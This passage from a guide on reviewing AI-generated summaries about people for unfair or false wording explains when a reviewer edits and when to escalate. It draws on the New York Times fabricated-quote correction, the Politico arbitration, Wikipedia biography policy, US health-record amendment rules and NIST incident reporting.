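| A missing fact that changes the meaning | Defamation by implication, completion of data, the duty of care over references | Every summary omits something |
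| An irrelevant health or religious detail | Data protection, discrimination | A discrimination claim usually needs worse treatment as well |
| Milder or harsher words for one group | Discrimination | Connecting the words to a decision |

Reviewers should check accusations of crime, dishonesty or professional failure first, because these carry the greatest legal risk. Checking a text for fairness also makes it easier to defend. A reviewer who traces each claim to the record can show where it came from, and keeping the attribution avoids presenting a complaint as fact. Keeping the source record and the generated draft also helps, since a dispute may depend on who wrote which words.

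A complaint changes an organisation's legal position. Both Starbuck and the Munich publishers relied on having told Google about the problem. An organisation that receives a complaint should therefore check the text promptly and, if the accusation is serious, stop using it in the meantime. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes is not a safe substitute for these steps. If the person threatens to sue, or the text may already have influenced a decision about them, the reviewer should refer the case to a lawyer.

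The law also differs by country. In England, someone who publishes a damaging statement generally has to prove that it is true, and German courts often require the same. In the US, the person it describes usually has to prove that it is false. A company that sends the same generated profile to its offices in London, Munich and New York could therefore face a different dispute in each place.

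## When should a reviewer escalate instead of editing?

Reviewers can fix most unfair wording by editing the sentence. An edit is enough if the record shows what the right wording is and the harm stops once the wording changes. If either condition fails, the reviewer should escalate the problem to someone with the authority or expertise to decide it, often as well as editing the text.

Ana's review meets both conditions. Her manager's notes record that she led the migration, and nobody has acted on the draft, so changing "supported" to "led" fixes the problem. If the company had already used the draft to refuse her a pay rise, the edit would still be right, but it wouldn't get her the rise, and the reviewer probably couldn't reopen the decision.

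A reviewer should escalate when the record is unclear, because editing would put a guess into someone's file, where later readers will take it for fact. Escalation is also needed when the text has already done harm, since quietly correcting the document doesn't undo the consequences.

The higher the stakes, the less doubt a reviewer should tolerate before escalating. A reviewer who is slightly unsure about an accusation of theft should escalate it, but needn't do so over a word like "punctual". When the right correction is clear, the reviewer should make it even if the stakes are high. For example, if an unsent care summary omits a broken neck that the notes plainly record, the reviewer should put it back at once, because asking a manager would add a delay and no information.

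### When the record can't settle the wording

Editing can't settle a question if the record lacks the information, contradicts itself or contains only one person's account. For example, Marsh's former husband told a social worker that she drinks heavily, and she denies it. A reviewer can restore the attribution and her denial to a summary that left them out, but can't establish whether she drinks. If the summary is going to a court that will decide where her children live, the reviewer should escalate to someone with the authority to decide whether to investigate first.

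A reviewer should also escalate any serious unverified allegation, such as one of violence, fraud or professional negligence. Adding "allegedly" makes the sentence more accurate, but an employer may still withdraw a job offer after reading it. The reviewer often isn't the one who decides whether the allegation belongs in the text at all.

Sometimes the record itself seems slanted, for example when a manager notes complaints about women's emails but not men's. Someone senior to that manager should then look at the notes.

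Many gaps are less serious, and the reviewer can fill them by calling whoever wrote the notes. If the call settles the facts, the reviewer can go back to editing.

Reviewers should need less doubt to escalate when the text concerns a child, or an adult who can't easily check or challenge it, such as someone with advanced dementia. A six-year-old will not read the file that calls her "manipulative", and the description may be passed on to her next school. Accurate details can also put people in danger. A summary that reveals the new address of a woman hiding from a violent husband needs urgent attention from someone who can find out who has received it.

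### When people have already read or used the text

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as his own words. The quotation also ran in print, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost from the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*, reports that a reader apparently challenged the quotation the day after it was published. The *Times* corrected it on 1 May.

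The newspaper replaced the false quotation with real words from a speech and added an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces. In the note, the editors explained where the quotation came from and said the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The newspaper later reminded its freelance contributors what they must not submit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

A published fault should go to an editor who can issue a correction. Changing the invented quotation online would have taken a minute, but it would not have reached people who had read it in print or repeated it elsewhere. This case is easy because the quotation is plainly false. An editor may be much less willing to publish a correction about a slanted verb.

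American rules on health records go further in reaching earlier readers. Suppose a hospital's generated summary calls a patient "drug-seeking", and he asks the hospital to amend it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) gives the hospital 60 days to act, plus up to 30 more if it explains the delay in writing. If the hospital agrees, it must attach or link the amendment to every affected record. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people he says need the amendment, and anyone it knows has the old text and might rely on it in a way that harms him. Another hospital that receives the amendment must amend its own copy.

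The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. It must then explain its refusal in plain language and let him file a statement of disagreement. Whenever it later discloses the disputed text, it must include his statement or an accurate summary of it.

"Accurate and complete" is a weak test for unfair framing, since a hospital could defend calling a patient "drug-seeking" by arguing that he did seek drugs. The patient could more easily argue that the summary was incomplete if it left out that he had just had surgery. In either case, a reviewer who deleted the phrase without telling anyone would leave other hospitals with the old version and no reason to doubt it.

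### When the same fault keeps coming back

Suppose ten managers each check 20 AI-generated performance reviews a month, and 5% of the reviews understate what a woman did. Each manager gets about one such review a month, and those who notice the problem fix it and forget it. Across the company, there are about 120 of these reviews a year. If the managers catch half of them, 60 unfair reviews a year still end up in employees' files.

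When managers correct drafts well but don't report the problem, they also hide it from the people who could fix its cause. Those people see clean final texts and few complaints, and may reasonably conclude that the software works well.

Wikipedia's editors faced a version of this problem in November 2025. On the noticeboard where editors ask for help with biographies of living persons, one of them reported that a biography was automatically importing personal details from a linked database. The article gave no source for the date of birth. Another editor replied that he had recently noticed the same kind of fault in a different biography, which said, without apparent evidence, that a drag performer had appeared in three talent competitions. He replaced those details after seeing the discussion, and editors rebuilt the first article's fact box by hand. But the discussion of whether to block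 such imports by default was more useful, because a block would protect articles that nobody had checked.

A dispute at Politico, an American news company, shows why it matters who controls the AI tool. During the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, Politico put AI-generated summaries on its homepage without human editing. According to Talking Biz News, the union representing Politico's journalists alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars. The union also alleged that the company quietly removed errors without following its normal correction procedure.

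Deleting "criminal migrants" would fix one summary, but the next one could also go straight to the homepage. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and then took the case to arbitration. In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its union contract, which required notice of new AI tools and human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he also found that the company had left errors, missing context and stylebook violations uncorrected.

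Politico's leaders told staff that they respected the decision (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The company later agreed not to revive the summaries and to shut down a second tool, which wrote policy reports for subscribers (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

Most of the published detail comes from the union, which had an interest in the outcome. The ruling was about a contract, so it doesn't establish that the summaries treated migrants unfairly. It shows that staff can force a decision about a tool they couldn't fix by editing, although this decision took about 15 months.

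A shared log lets reviewers find recurring faults with much less work. For each fault, they could record the date, the tool, the faulty words and what the source supported. They should report a suspected difference between groups without waiting to prove it. A paired audit can test the suspicion, and the tool's owner is better placed than a single reviewer to order one.

### When someone else should decide

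Reviewers who are allowed to edit drafts often have no right to change a doctor's signed note, a witness statement or a referee's letter. If one of these is unfair, the reviewer should send it back to its author, or to someone who can add a correction beside it, because rewriting it would attribute words to the author that they didn't write.

Reviewers should also step aside when they have an interest in the result. Under Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, an editor who is in a significant dispute with someone, or is their avowed rival, should not edit that person's biography. If Ana's reviewer had sent one of the two complaints about her emails, Ana would find even a fair edit hard to trust. A close friend of Ana's should step aside too.

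If the person described in a text complains about it, someone other than the reviewer who approved it should usually handle the complaint, because that reviewer is a poor judge of whether the text was fair. A misspelt name needs only a correction and an apology, but if the complaint is about a phrase such as "does not engage", someone else should check the record and ask the person what is missing from it.

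Complaints deserve a real check, whoever makes them. In November 2025 an anonymous user objected to a paragraph in Wikipedia's article on Ann Simonton, which claimed she had lied in a radio interview about crime. An editor compared the paragraph with the cited reports, found that they supported what Simonton had said, and removed the paragraph.

Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should be lenient with people who try to fix their own biographies. If someone deletes part of an article about themselves, editors should invite an explanation instead of treating the deletion as vandalism. But under the same policy, editors should not remove appropriate material simply because its subject dislikes it. A reviewer who deleted every criticism that drew a complaint would be unfair to people who never complain.

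### Where to send the problem

The right recipient is the person who can do whatever the edit can't.

| Problem | Who should receive it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A published text is unfair | Senior editor | Correct or withdraw it, and tell readers |
| A text may have affected someone's care or safety | Clinical or case lead | Reassess the person and reopen the decision |
| Someone asks to correct their data, or private details have reached the wrong reader | Data protection officer, who advises an organisation on handling personal data | Guide the response and help trace who has the text |
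| Someone threatens to sue, or a grave accusation has already spread | Lawyer | Advise on what to keep, correct and say |
| A tool repeats a fault or seems to treat groups differently | The tool's owner, who may contact the supplier | Change the prompt, order an audit or switch it off |

A reviewer may need to escalate one case to two people. If a care tool has understated a woman's needs, the reviewer should tell the case lead what she needs and report the fault to the tool's owner. A supplier rarely needs the real file, and it is safer to send an invented record that reproduces the fault.

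If the person who usually receives escalations caused the problem, the reviewer should go to someone more senior or outside that team. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends protecting staff who report legal violations or well-supported risks to public safety.

The guide also suggests that an incident report include at least an identification number, a title, the reporter's name, the system or source, the data involved, the date, a description, the impact, and who was affected. Under its definition, an incident can harm one person or, as with systematic discrimination, many at once. It separately recommends recording errors and near misses, so a fault that a reviewer catches in time still belongs in the log.

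That list would help a tool's owner, but it isn't enough for a decision about one person. The recipient also needs the disputed words beside the relevant part of the record, and a clear request. Here is an invented example:

> The summary for Thursday's child protection meeting states that Mr Doyle hits his son. The file contains one report of this, from a neighbour on 3 May, and Mr Doyle's denial on 5 May. I can't tell who is right. The school received the summary yesterday. I have stopped further copies and kept the original. Please decide today whether anyone should see the boy before Thursday, and what we should tell the school.

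The message gives a deadline and names the one outside reader who already has the text. It doesn't include the whole file, because every extra reader of an unproven allegation adds to the possible harm. Wikipedia similarly asks people posting to its noticeboard to link to defamatory material instead of pasting it.

### Whether to hold the text meanwhile

If nobody needs the text today, the reviewer should hold it until someone has resolved the dispute. If someone does need it, the reviewer can send the parts that are clear from the record and mark what is still in dispute. Holding a text isn't always the cautious choice, because a late reference can lose someone a job and a late care summary can leave someone without help.

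Existing procedures handle the disputed wording in different ways.

| Procedure | What happens first | What happens to the old wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biography | An editor removes contentious, poorly sourced claims at once | It normally stays in the page's history, and anyone who wants to restore it must justify doing so |
| The *New York Times* correction | The newspaper replaces the false quotation | A note explains to readers what was wrong |
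| US health record | The provider considers the request | It stays, with the amendment or the patient's disagreement linked to it |
| NIST's incident process | The organisation records the fault and may escalate it | The process deals with the AI system, so other rules must cover the text |

Wikipedia's procedure is the fastest. In 2006, its co-founder Jimmy Wales advised editors to remove any suspicious, unsourced claim that would be libellous if false, and then ask about it on the discussion page. Editors can also ask a special team to remove personal details or possibly libellous statements from the page's history. The policy recommends a bland note on the edit to avoid drawing attention to the details.

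Administrators may enforce the removal of clear violations themselves, but they should ask an uninvolved administrator to handle less clear cases. Editors who keep deleting and restoring the same claim should take the dispute to the noticeboard.

An encyclopedia can remove a claim first because it loses little by omitting it for a week. But in a child protection file, the neighbour's report may be the only warning that Mr Doyle's son is in danger, so the reviewer should keep it, with its source and the father's denial, while someone qualified decides what to do. Reviewers have another reason to keep the old wording in health records, since a later doctor may need to know what an earlier one had read.

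### Six cases

All of these cases are invented. Escalation would be excessive in the first two.

| Case | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unsent review credits a trainee with "assisting" at a stocktake. According to the notes, she ran it. The reviewer hasn't seen this fault before. | Edit and log it | The record supplies the verb, and nobody has relied on the draft |
| An unpublished staff profile of a new caretaker mentions his divorce. | Edit | Readers have no use for the detail, and cutting it ends the problem |
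| A bank's summary calls a customer "a fraudster". The file contains only a shopkeeper's accusation. The bank will decide tomorrow whether to close her account. | Hold the summary and escalate to the fraud team's lead | The record can't settle a serious allegation, and she could lose her account |
| A care summary left out two falls. The council cut the man's visits last week after reading it. | Correct it and escalate to the case lead today | The record settles the wording, but only the council can restore the visits |
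| For the fourth time this month, a housing tool writes that a landlord "states" and a tenant "claims". | Edit, and send all four examples to the tool's owner | Each edit is easy, but the fault will return |
| A reviewer receives a draft reference for the man who beat her to a promotion. It calls him "difficult". | Pass it to another reviewer | She has an interest in the result, even if her edit would be fair |

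Whether to escalate depends on the details of the case. If the caretaker's profile had already gone to every parent at a school, he should have a say in what happens next, and an editor might need to withdraw the profile. If a court conviction supported the accusation in the shopkeeper's case, the reviewer could replace "fraudster" with the offence and the date.

### The cost of escalating too much

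Escalation takes time from people who have little of it. If a senior manager spent 15 minutes on each of the 140 company passages that the detector flagged, the job would take 35 hours. The manager would need only two and a half hours if reviewers could settle 130 of the flags from the record and escalate the other ten.

A manager who receives 140 reports, most of them trivial, may also stop reading carefully before reaching the one about a child. Reviewers may stop using their own judgement if they can pass every awkward adjective to someone else. The person described has to wait too, sometimes for a document that was never seriously unfair.

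Asking more people to weigh in doesn't always bring a faster decision. In another noticeboard discussion from late 2025, two Wikipedia editors argued for a week over whether a biography should mention a police investigation that had not led to charges. A third editor told them that repeating the same posts in several places wasn't a way to resolve a dispute, and later warned that one or both might lose the right to edit. It would have been better to put one question to one person or group with the power to answer it.

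The harm from escalating too little is easier to overlook because it falls mainly on the person described. A manager will complain about needless reports, but a man whose care visits stopped may never learn that a summary left out his falls. A reviewer who is unsure has good reason to escalate when the possible harm is serious.

This rule rests on reasoning and existing procedures, not on experiments that compared thresholds. The 60-day limit for American health records is a legal deadline and doesn't show how long a correction can safely wait. NIST recommends that organisations escalate an incident to their risk managers when it meets set criteria for switching off a system, but lets each organisation choose those criteria.

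An organisation can adjust its threshold for escalation by recording what happens to each report. If senior staff nearly always approve the wording the reviewer proposed, reviewers are probably escalating too much. If complaints keep revealing faults that reviewers had noticed and fixed without escalating, they are escalating too little.
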